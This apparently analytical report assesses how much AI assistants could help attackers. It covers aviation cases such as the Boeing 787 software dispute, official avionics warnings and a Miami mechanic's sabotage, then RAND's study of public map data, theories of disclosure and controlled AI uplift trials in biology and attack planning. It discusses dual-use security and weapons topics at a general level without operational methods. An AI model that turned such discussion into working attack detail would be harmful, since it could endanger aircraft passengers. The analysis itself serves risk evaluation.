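### Ruben Santamarta and the Boeing 787

In August 2019 Ruben Santamarta, of the security company IOActive, told the Black Hat conference in Las Vegas that he had found weaknesses in the Boeing 787. He had found some of the aircraft's software on the internet and reverse-engineered it, working out how it functioned from the finished program. He described "attack paths" that might lead from less critical networks, such as the one for passenger entertainment, to the avionics. He admitted that he could not test these paths because he had no aircraft.

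IOActive had reported the findings to Boeing, its suppliers and several federal agencies before the conference. Boeing's engineers spent three or four months and millions of dollars testing the findings in laboratories and on an aircraft, and concluded that nobody could exploit the paths. Boeing sent its results to the FAA and the Department of Homeland Security, and told IOActive its conclusion. IOActive was not persuaded, because Boeing gave no details of the controls that would stop an attacker.

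The public exchange was harsher. *Software Vulnerabilities in the Boeing 787* (Schneier, 2019) quotes a Boeing statement accusing IOActive of examining one part of the network with "rudimentary tools" and presenting the result irresponsibly. Schneier, a well-known security writer, said he would bet money that Boeing was wrong. The FAA also disputed Santamarta's report, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Boeing 787 jet entertainment system software vulnerable to hacking, engineer says* (2019).

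Santamarta had analysed code but had not attacked a working aircraft. Boeing had run tests on a real aircraft, though its critics could not check them. Boeing's evidence bears more directly on whether the attack would work, so its conclusion is more likely to be right. However, a denial from the industry does not always mean there was nothing to fix. When Santamarta reported a different weakness in 2018, in aircraft satellite communications, an aviation trade group answered that its members had dealt with it years before, but at least one supplier still issued a patch.

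The dispute also gives a rough idea of how hard it is to turn a theoretical flaw into a working attack. Boeing's engineers had designed the aircraft and had one to test on, but they still needed months to decide whether any of the attack paths would work. An outsider would face the same question with neither advantage. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difficulty, because Boeing had to rule out every path and an attacker needs only one that works.

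Boeing later set up a council where outside researchers work with its engineers, and a website for reporting weaknesses. Such arrangements were still unusual. Fewer than 10% of the companies at one aviation security summit had a disclosure programme.

### What official warnings disclose

Government agencies that publish warnings about aircraft systems have to tell owners enough to protect themselves without teaching attackers. In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is largely responsible for this. CISA's 2019 alert, *CAN Bus Network Implementation in Avionics*, relayed a report by the security company Rapid7 about the networks that connect instruments in small aircraft. An intruder could make the instruments show false readings, and a pilot who relied on them might lose control of the aircraft.

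CISA named no manufacturer or model and published no instructions, but it did state the main condition for the attack: unsupervised physical access to the aircraft. It therefore advised owners to restrict access as well as they could. It also suggested that aircraft manufacturers look at the safeguards carmakers had developed against similar physical attacks.

CISA called the alert "early notice" of someone else's findings and did not claim to have confirmed them. The American business aviation association (NBAA, 2019) pointed out that the researchers had announced their report in a promotional blog post about an upcoming hacker convention. Security companies have a commercial interest in alarming findings, but that does not affect whether a particular finding is correct.

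On 21 January 2025, CISA (2025) announced an advisory on TCAS II, which warns airline crews of nearby aircraft and tells them to climb or descend to avoid a collision. The announcement gave only the system's name and referred readers to the advisory for technical details and countermeasures. The FAA has described collision avoidance as an additional check on the traffic information pilots get from other aircraft's position broadcasts, so a weakness in TCAS II would matter even if crews never relied on it alone.

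The most recent official warning is GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), a report on threats to aircraft communications published in September under the same main title as an earlier GAO report. GAO found that the applications that the FAA, pilots and others use to exchange text messages are vulnerable to interception and forgery, partly because of limits in how they verify a sender. A false message could delay flights or compromise safety. The FAA had identified such threats but had not finished assessing the risks or how to reduce them.

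The CISA alert and GAO's summary both describe what might go wrong and roughly why, but not how to cause it. An AI assistant that supplied the method would add far more than one that paraphrased the warning, because the method may not be public at all.

### The mechanic in Miami

On 17 July 2019 Abdul-Majeed Marouf Ahmed Alani, a mechanic at Miami International Airport, tampered with a navigation-related part of an American Airlines Boeing 737. The aircraft was due to fly to Nassau with 150 people on board. An error message appeared when the crew increased engine power for take-off, so they stopped and returned to the gate. Another mechanic found the tampering during an inspection in the airline's hangar. Surveillance cameras had recorded much of what Alani did that day, and fellow workers identified him.

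Alani's motive was overtime pay. He told investigators that he was upset about stalled contract talks between the union and the airline and wanted to create extra maintenance work. He then worked overtime on the aircraft he had disabled. His lawyer said that he badly needed money for his children's college costs, among other things, according to the Associated Press' *Airline mechanic gets 3 years for sabotaging jetliner*.

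Prosecutors at first suggested a link to terrorism because the FBI had found Islamic State videos on his phone. They later told the court they had found no connection to any extremist group, and the judge saw no evidence of one either.

Alani pleaded guilty in December 2019 to attempted destruction of an aircraft. He was sentenced to 37 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former American Airlines Mechanic Sentenced to Prison for Attempting to Destroy* (2020). The sentence could have been two or three times as long if the judge had found that he meant to bring the aircraft down, according to the Miami Herald's *American Airlines mechanic sentenced to three years for tampering with plane*, but she accepted an agreement between prosecutors and the defense that he had been reckless.

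The extent of the danger is disputed. An expert for the defence said there was none, and the aircraft did have a backup for the part. The pilot disagreed in a court declaration, and Alani had told investigators that he would not have let his family fly on the aircraft. The aircraft detected the problem, but Alani wanted the airline to find a fault, so it is unclear how well the safeguards would work against someone trying to hide one.

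### Access as the main barrier

Alani had worked for the airline for 30 years. His job had given him training, a pass to the aircraft and a plausible reason to be near it, so a chatbot could have added nothing. GAO considers insiders a particular threat for the same reasons, citing their "proximity to and unique knowledge of aviation". Santamarta, by contrast, could analyse software expertly but had no aircraft on which to check his analysis.

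General explanations of how avionics work are easy to find, and they are what a chatbot supplies most readily. Physical access, proprietary documents and knowledge of how a certified aircraft detects and tolerates faults are much scarcer, and engineers and mechanics mostly acquire that knowledge at work. In the terms of the earlier table, a good explanation raises the chance that an outsider knows enough, but the chance that he meets every other requirement stays close to zero. Uplift would be greater for someone who already has access to aircraft but no technical training. Airports employ many such people, and the best protections against them are supervision, cameras and attentive colleagues, which work regardless of how much an insider knows.

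The main objection is that AI models can now do more than explain things. Reverse-engineering the 787's software took a specialist in 2019, but a model that can analyse programs might let a less skilled person do similar work, or let a specialist do much more of it. The flaw-finding agents in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* are good evidence that finding flaws in software in general is starting to take less skill, though they do not show that anyone has used a model to find a way into an aircraft.

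Two features of aviation strengthen the objection. First, aircraft increasingly contain ordinary commercial software, which industry officials told GAO was a key concern, and an attacker can study such software without going near an aircraft. Second, repairs are slow. The same officials said that changing one line of safety-critical flight software can take a year and cost about $1 million because of the testing and review. Attackers do not have to go through this process. If models help everyone find flaws faster, manufacturers will know about more flaws than they can quickly fix, even though they also have the source code and the aircraft.

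But finding a flaw is only one step, and nothing in the software evidence suggests that a model can replace the months of testing Boeing needed to check Santamarta's findings. Airliners also have physical safeguards that analyzing code does not remove. Some links carry data in only one direction, and a switch in the wheels blocks changes to avionics software while the aircraft is in the air.

Physical access therefore remains the main barrier to tampering that requires someone to touch the aircraft, and better software analysis changes little. The barrier is lower for systems that communicate with the outside world, such as the text messaging in GAO's September report, because an attacker may be able to reach them without entering an airport. Manufacturers and airlines keep adding such connections, which make physical access less necessary and technical knowledge more valuable, and so increase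 what a capable model could add.

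## How much is already public, and how that has been measured

People who doubt that chatbots add much to attacks usually point out that the information is already public. Researchers can test part of that claim by listing what is public, judging whether it would help an attacker, and looking for the same information elsewhere. Two American studies did some of this long before AI assistants existed, one on maps of infrastructure and one on instructions for making bombs.

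### Maps and geographical data after September 11

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, some US agencies withdrew maps, aerial images and databases from public view. Officials had to decide quickly, with little guidance and no agreed way to tell dangerous data from harmless data. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies maps and imagery to the US military, asked RAND to find out how much the public data could help an attacker. The resulting study, *Mapping the Risks*, appeared in 2004.

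The researchers first worked out what attackers would need by analysing hypothetical attacks on many kinds of site. *America's Publicly Available Geospatial Information* (Baker, Lachman and colleagues, 2004), a summary of the study, separates choosing and locating a target from planning the attack. Information for choosing and locating targets is abundant, but planning takes detailed, current knowledge of a particular place, which its owners rarely publish.

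The team then searched more than 5,000 federal websites and identified 465 programmes, offices and initiatives, at 30 agencies and departments, that published geographical data. From these they picked the 629 datasets that looked most likely to contain sensitive information. They also searched more than 2,000 non-federal websites and sampled over 300 alternative sources, including companies, universities, local governments and private citizens.

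The researchers rated every dataset for usefulness and uniqueness. A dataset was useful if it would help someone choose a target or plan an attack, and unique if an attacker could not easily get the same information elsewhere, for instance by visiting the site. Fewer than 6% of the datasets (at most 37) seemed potentially useful. Fewer than 1% (at most 6) seemed both useful and unique, and agencies had already withdrawn those from public access. The researchers found no dataset that an attacker would have needed.

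These percentages probably overstate the danger of federal data as a whole, because the team picked the most suspicious datasets. However, the ratings were analysts' judgements, and nobody tested whether a person could do more with the data than without it. The title of RAND's press release, *Publicly Available Federal Geospatial Information of Little Unique Use to Terrorists* (2004), is a fair summary of the numbers, but the team was more guarded in the study itself, writing that they could not conclude whether the data gave attackers a special benefit.

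The numbers are low partly because attackers are flexible. Someone who cannot find a particular detail can often pick another target or method, so hardly any single dataset is indispensable. This makes publishing any one dataset less worrying, but it also means that withholding one will seldom stop an attacker.

Because of its terms of reference and limited time, RAND's study left out sensitive information that someone might create by combining data from different sources. This gap matters a great deal for chatbots. RAND acknowledged that an attacker might gain more from the combined data than from each piece separately, but did not measure how much more.

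In June 2005 the Federal Geographic Data Committee, which coordinates mapping across the US government, turned RAND's approach into official advice. Under its *Guidelines for Providing Appropriate Access to Geospatial Data*, an agency may safeguard data only if the data would help someone select a target or carry out an attack, no open source contains the same information, and the security risk of releasing it outweighs the public benefit. If anyone can observe the information or look it up, safeguarding "is not justified". The rationale is that withholding one copy achieves little while others remain available, and that organisations making contradictory decisions undo each other's efforts.

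The committee also warned agencies that the police and security experts advising them may overestimate the risk from a dataset, and are unlikely to know how many other sources contain the same information. But it said that data derived by combining several datasets presented "special challenges", and told agencies to assess the combination separately. By the same logic, finding every fact in a chatbot's answer somewhere online does not prove that the assembled answer is harmless.

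### Bomb-making manuals and the people who used them

RAND had not investigated what real attackers read, but the US Justice Department had tried to seven years earlier. Within hours of the Oklahoma City bombing in April 1995, someone posted a recipe for a similar bomb on the internet. The Senate voted to outlaw such instruction, but the ban did not survive negotiations with the House, and in 1996 Congress ordered a study instead. An interdepartmental committee produced the Department of Justice's *Report on the Availability of Bombmaking Information* (1997).

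The committee surveyed books, pamphlets and other printed material, and then the internet. The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) quotes the committee's conclusions that anyone interested could "easily obtain detailed instructions" and that ordinary reference books were among the sources. The internet had made the material easier to get.

The department was more tentative about whether criminals had used the material. It found "circumstantial evidence" that defendants in a number of cases had relied on published instructions, and police agencies expected such instructions to keep playing a significant role in future attacks. The department therefore thought the information was both easy to get and useful to criminals.

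The evidence is weaker on how much the manuals helped. Investigators who find a manual among a suspect's belongings know he had it and can guess he read it, but they cannot tell whether he would have managed with a different manual, with help from a friend, or without any help. To find out, the committee would have needed to compare offenders who had such instructions with similar people who did not.

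In 1999 Congress made it a federal crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison, to teach anyone to make or use explosives or weapons of mass destruction if the teacher intends the lesson to be used for a violent federal crime or knows that the pupil does. The Justice Department had advised that the Constitution's protection of free speech would not allow a general ban on publishing the information. The offence therefore depends on what the teacher intends or knows, and it applies even if the information is already public.

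### What the public record on satellite navigation is for

Nobody seems to have repeated RAND's survey for satellite navigation. It would be a large job, because the public documents are of several kinds and written for different readers. Peer-reviewed surveys compare ways of detecting and withstanding interference, mainly for engineers who design receivers. Regulators publish bulletins for airlines, controllers and manufacturers. Industry bodies turn the bulletins into procedures and training, and incident maps show where interference is happening.

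EASA issued the fourth revision of its bulletin on satellite interference on 3 July 2026. Among other things, EASA asks airlines to practise jamming and spoofing scenarios in training, and manufacturers to work out how interference affects their products and tell operators. Its list for the 30 days to 25 November 2026 covers 49 regions of airspace. A crew about to fly through one of them can check the other navigation equipment beforehand and agree on what to do. The list is of little use to anyone who wants to cause interference, because it gives only locations.

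*Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), guidance from CANSO, the trade body for air traffic control organisations, opens with an incident that shows why controllers need this information. In April 2024, in clear weather, an airliner was turning towards the runway at 1,800 feet when its terrain warning went off. The crew abandoned the landing and climbed to 6,500 feet without clearance, although the published procedure stopped at 2,000 feet. No other aircraft happened to be above them. A controller who knows that spoofing causes false terrain warnings can anticipate such a climb and keep the airspace clear.

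According to CANSO, current avionics and air traffic systems do not detect spoofing automatically, so airline pilots and controllers have to recognise it by its symptoms. Keeping those symptoms secret is impractical, because a document that reaches everyone who might encounter spoofing is public in practice, even if it is marked confidential. Manufacturers also need to know the effects of spoofing to design receivers that withstand them.

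Most of these documents describe effects and countermeasures. A crew can learn all it needs to know about a false position without learning how anyone produced it. The research literature is different, because engineers who test a receiver against false signals have to know a good deal about those signals. The statement "it's all public" is plainly true of what interference does to an aircraft, but it is much harder to assess whether it is true of how to cause the interference.

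In an early and very informal check of how well an AI assistant could reproduce the general part of this record, the Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation asked Microsoft's Copilot in February 2024 for a short account of GPS vulnerability. *What Copilot AI says about GPS vulnerability* (2024) reports that Copilot "got most of it right", which the foundation's editor took as a sign that the available information was plentiful and mostly consistent. This was one general question to a model that is now nearly three years old, so it is mainly of historical interest. But the editor also noticed that Copilot had cited documents that the foundation's own specialists had forgotten or had never seen.

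### When publishing helps attackers more than defenders

Three theories of disclosure help identify which public information is a concern. Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Besides the attention hazards described earlier, he distinguishes data hazards, in which specific details create the risk, from idea hazards, in which a general idea is enough. Sometimes showing that something is possible encourages others to try it.

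The main idea hazards in satellite navigation have already passed. The Texas demonstrations showed more than a decade ago that spoofing works, and newspapers now cover it, so a chatbot that explains what spoofing is reveals no new idea. Data hazards remain, because specific technical details can still be hard to find or unpublished. Bostrom's categories do not measure how large any of these risks are, and he says he is not weighing them against the benefits of information.

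The legal scholar Peter Swire did try to weigh the two sides. Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, starts from a contradiction between two slogans. Computer scientists say that there is no security through obscurity, while wartime posters warned that loose lips sink ships. He resolves it by asking separately how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders, which gives four cases:

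| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

An army keeps the positions of its land mines secret because the enemy would benefit from knowing them and outsiders have little to teach it about laying mines. But software developers may gain from publishing their code, because outsiders find and fix mistakes in it. Swire adds that secrecy works best against a first attack, because attackers who can probe a defence easily and repeatedly will learn how it works anyway.

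Different kinds of navigation information belong in different cells of the table. The faintness of satellite signals is public domain, since attackers and defenders have known about it for decades. EASA's bulletin is closest to the open-source case, because it helps crews a lot and the states responsible for most spoofing learn nothing from it. An unrepaired flaw in a particular receiver is a case for information sharing, in which the finder tells only the manufacturer and the affected airlines. Swire's point about first attacks also favours openness about symptoms. Armed forces have already disturbed the receivers of many thousands of airliners, so keeping the symptoms secret would mostly hide them from pilots.

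The third theory comes from a debate about AI. In 2019 OpenAI delayed the full release of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. Critics borrowed two arguments from computer security, that attackers would build their own model anyway and that defenders needed to study the threat. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, replied that these arguments work for software because software is unusually easy to repair. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks and send it to everyone over the internet.

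In 2003 a computer scientist published a weakness in the master-key systems that many offices and hotels use. Locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility, because the only complete remedy was to replace the system, building by building. Navigation receivers are more like these locks than like web browsers, which can be updated quickly. They stay in service for decades, they are installed in aircraft, ships and ground equipment with many different owners, and changes to avionics must be certified. If someone published the details of a new weakness, attackers might be able to exploit it for many years before every vulnerable receiver was fixed or replaced.

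This argument applies to methods much more than to symptoms. A crew can defend itself by changing what it does, without changing its receiver, and a bulletin can bring about that change in weeks. Shevlane and Dafoe make a similar distinction for nuclear weapons, pointing out that a blueprint for a centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker. Similarly, a pilot has no use for instructions on transmitting false signals. Receiver manufacturers sometimes need that knowledge, but they are few enough that researchers can inform them privately.

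Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can apply it. They argue that a publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. A state's electronic warfare unit is above this zone for most questions about jamming, and someone who cannot follow a technical paper is below it. An AI assistant may extend the zone to some people who were below it by explaining the paper to them. If so, a paper that was safe to publish in 2010, when only specialists could use it, may help more people now.

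### From "it is public" to "the answer adds nothing"

The strongest version of the argument from availability is that everything in the model's answer is already public, and that a motivated attacker would have found, understood and trusted it without the model. If all of this is true, the attacker would have ended up with the same knowledge anyway, so the marginal uplift is zero and refusing to answer only inconveniences pilots, students and engineers.

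For many questions, the claim that the information is already public is true, or close to it. A person who asks a chatbot why aircraft near Schiphol lost GPS will learn nothing he couldn't have read in a newspaper. Specialists already know where to find the literature. RAND's figures also support the claim, since nearly every useful dataset had a substitute. Refusing to answer can also backfire, as Bostrom warned, by drawing attention to the information withheld.

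Swire compared the belief that outsiders already know everything relevant to the strong version of the efficient-market hypothesis, on which share prices reflect all existing information, public or private. Shostack + Friends (2004), a security blog, argued that defenders of open source need not assume anything so strong. It proposed three markets for information (public, restricted and underground), which differ in how quickly they absorb news and how much each transaction costs. The comparison is also useful for chatbots, because a model that adds no information to the public market can still greatly reduce the time and effort needed to find information there. Some people who would not have made the effort before may then do so.

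Part of that effort goes into finding the information. RAND's team of professionals, who knew what they were looking for, needed several person-months to establish what the federal government had published on its own websites. Public information also includes material that isn't online. The federal guidelines counted as open-source anything that a member of the public could lawfully obtain by request or observation, whether free or paid. A document in a distant archive meets that definition, but most people will never read it. The Copilot check suggests that even experts lose track of their own literature. An assistant with a good search tool closes most of the gap between what is public and what people can find, but an ordinary search engine, which is part of the baseline, had already closed much of it.

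Some public information is outdated, mistaken or contradictory, and a beginner may not be able to tell which. RAND thought that attackers would generally want more reliable and more current information than public geographical data offered. A model helps with this if it weighs sources well instead of repeating their mistakes. Unreliable information is a small problem for general facts about jamming and spoofing, because the published accounts mostly agree, but it is probably a larger one for technical details, which fewer people have checked.

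Language is less of a barrier to using public sources than it used to be. Some of the reporting on the interference of November 2026 appeared in Dutch, Danish and Ukrainian, and specialist literature exists in many more languages. A chatbot can search and summarise sources in all of these languages in one conversation. But translation software could already produce a readable version of a foreign article once someone had found it. Whether a baseline "without AI" includes such software is a matter of definition, and analysts should state their choice because it determines whether this gain counts as uplift.

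The largest gap in these measurements is synthesis, meaning how hard it is to gather and combine all the facts a project needs. GAO's investigators were describing separate facts when they said that the chatbots had told them nothing new, and RAND's inventory rated datasets one at a time. Assessing each item separately can be misleading. Suppose a project depends on ten public facts, and a person working alone has a 90% chance of finding and understanding each of them. If the ten are independent, the chance of getting them all is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%. If a model raises each chance to 98%, the chance of getting them all rises to 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or about 82%. The uplift ratio, meaning performance with the model divided by performance without it, is then about 2.3, although every fact was public and nearly anyone could have found any one of them.

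The real ratio is probably lower, because people who are good at finding one fact tend to be good at finding the next, and a patient person can keep looking after a failure. Still, an inventory of the public record would list the same ten facts whether the ratio was 1 or 2.3.

Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers deciding whether to publish should disregard the excuse that similar work already exists or that somebody else will soon publish it. They should ask which decision they would want the whole field to adopt. The same rule is a further reason to leave rival chatbots out of the baseline when measuring what an assistant adds. The baseline should still include existing literature, because attackers already have it.

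*Protecting Sensitive Information*, an article in Homeland Security Affairs, makes a related case for self-restraint about sensitive material that is already public. It starts from the premise that such material matters only if adversaries are ready to exploit it, and says there is little doubt that they are, because gathering information from open sources is an established practice in intelligence work. However, intelligence services are also the readers who least need a chatbot's help.

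## Controlled trials of what an AI model adds

Researchers use controlled uplift trials to study what people manage to do with public facts, which an inventory of those facts can't show. The trials compare people who have an AI model with similar people who have only the baseline. Published trials cover attack planning with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials, practical work in a biology laboratory, and hacking. Nobody appears to have published one on satellite navigation or avionics, so any estimate for those subjects has to rely on trials in other subjects.

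### How a trial works

Researchers first choose whom to test, because a model may help novices and specialists to very different degrees. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that Amazon ran with Nemesys Insights. In three of its four subject areas, the trial accepted only people with a little relevant education, such as one college course, but no completed degree in the field. The researchers reasoned that complete beginners could not act on a model's advice and that experts did not need it. This restriction makes the result easier to interpret, but it excludes any expert whom a model would help to work faster.

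Next the researchers set the baseline by deciding what the control group may use. This has become harder because search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, blocked all known AI tools on the participants' devices and on the network. Even so, 4 of the 76 people in their control group admitted to using AI occasionally to help them study. Secret AI use improves the control group's results, which makes the uplift look smaller than it is.

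The researchers then assign people to the two groups at random. If participants chose their own group, those who picked the AI might already be more skilled or motivated, and the researchers couldn't separate that advantage from the model's effect. Randomisation works less well in small trials, because chance can put most of the skilled people in one group. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had only 40 participants in *Beyond Automation*, so they paired people with similar experience and randomly gave the model to one member of each pair.

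All participants attempt the same task. Researchers cannot ask anyone to carry out a real attack, so they use harmless proxy tasks that call on similar skills. Scores on a proxy may be a poor guide to performance in a real attack. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest measuring how similar tasks are to one another and checking that proxy scores predict scores on comparable tasks. Their example of an adequate prediction is an out-of-sample *R*² above 0.25, which means that proxy scores account for more than a quarter of the variation in new data. This is a modest requirement, and researchers must still use judgement to decide what results on a harmless task imply about a real attack.

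Finally, graders score the work without knowing which group produced it, and the researchers compare the groups. Otherwise, a grader who expects AI to help may score unclear results from its users more generously. In the laboratory trial, two couriers collected everyone's samples and mixed them before anyone assessed them. In the Amazon trial, staff deleted remarks that would have revealed the use of a model.

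Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a third condition, in which the AI does the task alone. Comparing all three conditions shows whether people add anything to the AI's answers or merely pass them on. If the AI does better alone than with a novice, the trial has probably underestimated what a more skilful user could achieve with the AI.

### The uplift ratio and its ceiling

Vaccaro and colleagues write the uplift ratio as:

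*U* = (human with AI) / (human alone)

A ratio of 1 means that the model made no difference. The ratio has no units, so researchers can compare trials that used different measures. But it depends heavily on how well people do without the model. In the following example, two trials use a 100-point scale and the model adds 8 points in each:

| Control score | Score with AI | Gain | *U* | Highest possible *U* |
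|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 88 | 8 points | 1.10 | 1.25 |
| 8 | 16 | 8 points | 2.00 | 12.5 |

Scores cannot exceed 100, so if the control group scores 80, the ratio can be at most 100/80, or 1.25. Vaccaro and colleagues give *U* ≥ 5 as an example of the smallest effect that would matter for safety. No model could have reached that threshold in the first trial, because a fivefold improvement is possible only if the control group scores 20 or less. Extensive public information raises the control group's score and so lowers the maximum possible ratio.

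A low ratio can therefore mean that the model adds little or that the test was too easy to show what it adds. The same results look different when measured by failures. If the scores are percentages of attempts that succeed, the model in the first trial cuts failures by two-fifths, from 20% to 12%, while the model in the second cuts them by less than a tenth, from 92% to 84%. Someone who needs every step of a long project to work may care more about the first improvement.

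The ratio can also make a small change look dramatic. In the earlier model of an attack, the novice with no equipment or access had a ratio of 5 but gained less than one percentage point. If nobody in the control group succeeds, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a "novel-capability flag" that calls for the closest scrutiny. But in a small trial, a control group may have no successes by chance. If 20 people each have a 5% chance of succeeding without AI help, the probability that none of them succeeds is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36%.

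Researchers should therefore publish both scores along with the ratio. The ratio alone is a poor basis for a safety threshold when trials have such different baselines.

### How large a difference has to be

Two groups will almost never get exactly the same score, so researchers have to decide which differences to take seriously. Amazon called an uplift material only if the difference was statistically significant at the 5% level, after a correction for the number of comparisons, and the gain was at least 10% of the scale, or 10 points on a 100-point scale. Neither model in the example above would qualify. A rule based on points works better than a ratio when baselines are high, since a control group that scores 80 still leaves room for a gain of 10.

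The correction for multiple comparisons is more controversial. Amazon's graders rated many aspects of each plan, and the more comparisons researchers make, the more likely one is to look significant by chance. The Bonferroni correction, which Amazon used, divides the significance level by the number of comparisons, so with 20 comparisons, each would have to reach 0.25% instead of 5%. Vaccaro and colleagues object that such strict corrections can hide real dangers, and want researchers to publish both corrected and uncorrected results. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* is stricter, setting a significance level of 0.5% for new causal claims.

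Both positions are reasonable for different purposes. A company that advertises its product's benefits should have to meet a strict standard, because the main danger is a false claim of success. When a trial tests whether a model helps people cause harm, missing a real effect is the worse mistake. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters, and they say most existing trials are far too small.

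A trial that fails to find a significant difference has not shown that there is none. To show that any difference is negligible, researchers can use an equivalence test. They decide beforehand what range of effects would be negligible, then run two one-sided tests, one to rule out effects below that range and one to rule out effects above it. For a safety decision, the upper limit matters most. If a trial's margin of error runs from a ratio of 0.7 to 2.6, the researchers can reject a fivefold uplift with some confidence, but they cannot reject a doubling, so the trial is reassuring only if a doubling would not be alarming.

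### Trials of attack planning

RAND ran the first widely cited randomized trial, reported in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). Small teams planned biological attacks, some with the internet alone and others with a language model as well. According to Gupta and colleagues, there were 15 teams, the models dated from the summer of 2023, and the difference in the viability of the plans was not significant (*p* = 0.64). If the models had made no difference, chance would have produced a gap at least that large 64% of the time. But with 15 teams, the trial could have missed even a considerable uplift, and the models are now so old that the result is mainly of historical interest.

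Gupta and colleagues also summarise trials by AI developers. OpenAI tested 50 experts and 50 students with GPT-4 and found at most a mild uplift, which was not significant after correction. In 2025, Anthropic reported ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4, but each condition had only eight to ten people.

The Amazon trial was much larger, with 527 usable participant teams. Each team received a fictional attacker's profile, a budget and a scenario in one of the four subjects, and wrote a plan. The researchers divided the teams into three groups. Teams in the first group planned for a day without the model and revised their plans with it on a second day. Teams in the second never had the model, and teams in the third had it from the start. This let the researchers measure separately how much the model helped people write a new plan and how much it helped them improve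 an existing one. Four to six experts graded each plan without knowing whether a model had contributed to it.

Only the radiological plans met Amazon's standard for material uplift. The gains were clearest in the technical quality of plans that teams wrote with the model from the start. Biological and nuclear plans showed no material uplift. In the chemical domain, the model improved the operational side of existing plans almost enough to meet the standard, but it did not improve their technical side.

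These verdicts depend on Amazon's strict rule that a measure had to improve significantly in both kinds of comparison. A model that helped people write plans but not revise them would not have counted. In at least one domain, the two comparisons gave significant results in opposite directions, so someone who considers either kind of help dangerous would find the same data more worrying. Amazon was also testing its own unreleased model, although blind grading and published criteria limit how far that could have influenced the result. Amazon added safeguards before the wider release and reports that when it repeated the tests, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

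The trial also provides some of the best evidence that the quality of a model's answers is a poor measure of uplift. Experts rated the instruction behind 69% of the chemical plans and 68% of the radiological plans as equal to an expert's or better, but only the radiological plans showed material uplift. An evaluator who read the transcripts but never saw the control group would probably have considered the two subjects equally worrying.

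No one carried out these plans. The graders estimated how likely each step was to succeed, and experts' estimates of events that almost never happen are hard to check. The trial measured whether a model makes a plan look better to a specialist, which is related to, but not the same as, whether it makes an attack more likely.

### Biology on a screen and in a laboratory

Two trials published in February 2026 reached very different results with models of a similar generation. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on computer-based biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison.

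Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, an increase of about 3.4 times. The figure of 4.16 is reported with a margin of error for an odds ratio, which comes out higher because it divides successes by failures in each group before comparing them. The increase is large by either measure, but the novices with AI still got more than four-fifths of the answers wrong. Many did not realise this, and when people with AI said they were completely certain, their average score was only about 45%.

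In one of the eight tests, the AI did not help. The control group scored 0.58 and the group with AI scored 0.53. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper on the problem, and they suspect that this removed the need to search the literature, where a model could have helped most. Part of the instructions was also missing by mistake, and some models refused to answer, so the test is inconclusive. If the researchers' explanation is right, much of the uplift in the other tests came from finding public information.

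The AI models often did better alone than with a novice. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 0.49 by itself, while novices with access to several models averaged 0.25. The novices evidently did not use the models as well as they could have, so the trial may have underestimated what a more experienced user could do. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, a very difficult test of general knowledge and reasoning, the novices with access to models outscored the best model working alone.

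Hong and colleagues ran their experiment in a real laboratory. Their 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked on five tasks that stood in for building a virus and received no training in any of the tasks. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

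The main measure was how many people completed a sequence of three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant (*P* = 0.759). Using a statistical model that combined all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The effect of AI could therefore be anything from somewhat reducing success to more than doubling it, but an effect as large as the one on the computer-based tests looks unlikely.

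The laboratory trial was less sensitive than planned. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core sequence. So few people in either group finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. Its main result is therefore weak evidence that AI was useless, but decent evidence that AI did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers.

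Partial progress suggests that the models did help. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, and they grew cells successfully about six days sooner on average. But participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, and people who used AI more did not succeed more often. Beginners may learn things by watching someone handle equipment that they can't learn from written advice.

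The two trials are the best available evidence on how AI help with planning compares with AI help in carrying out a task. Models of similar ability roughly tripled novices' accuracy in on-screen tasks but had at most a moderate average effect in the laboratory, where tacit knowledge matters more. The comparison is imperfect because the participants and tasks differed and the laboratory trial was very imprecise.

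### Hacking

Hacking is easier to study because participants can attack a practice network without endangering anyone. The results also show that a trial can quickly become outdated.

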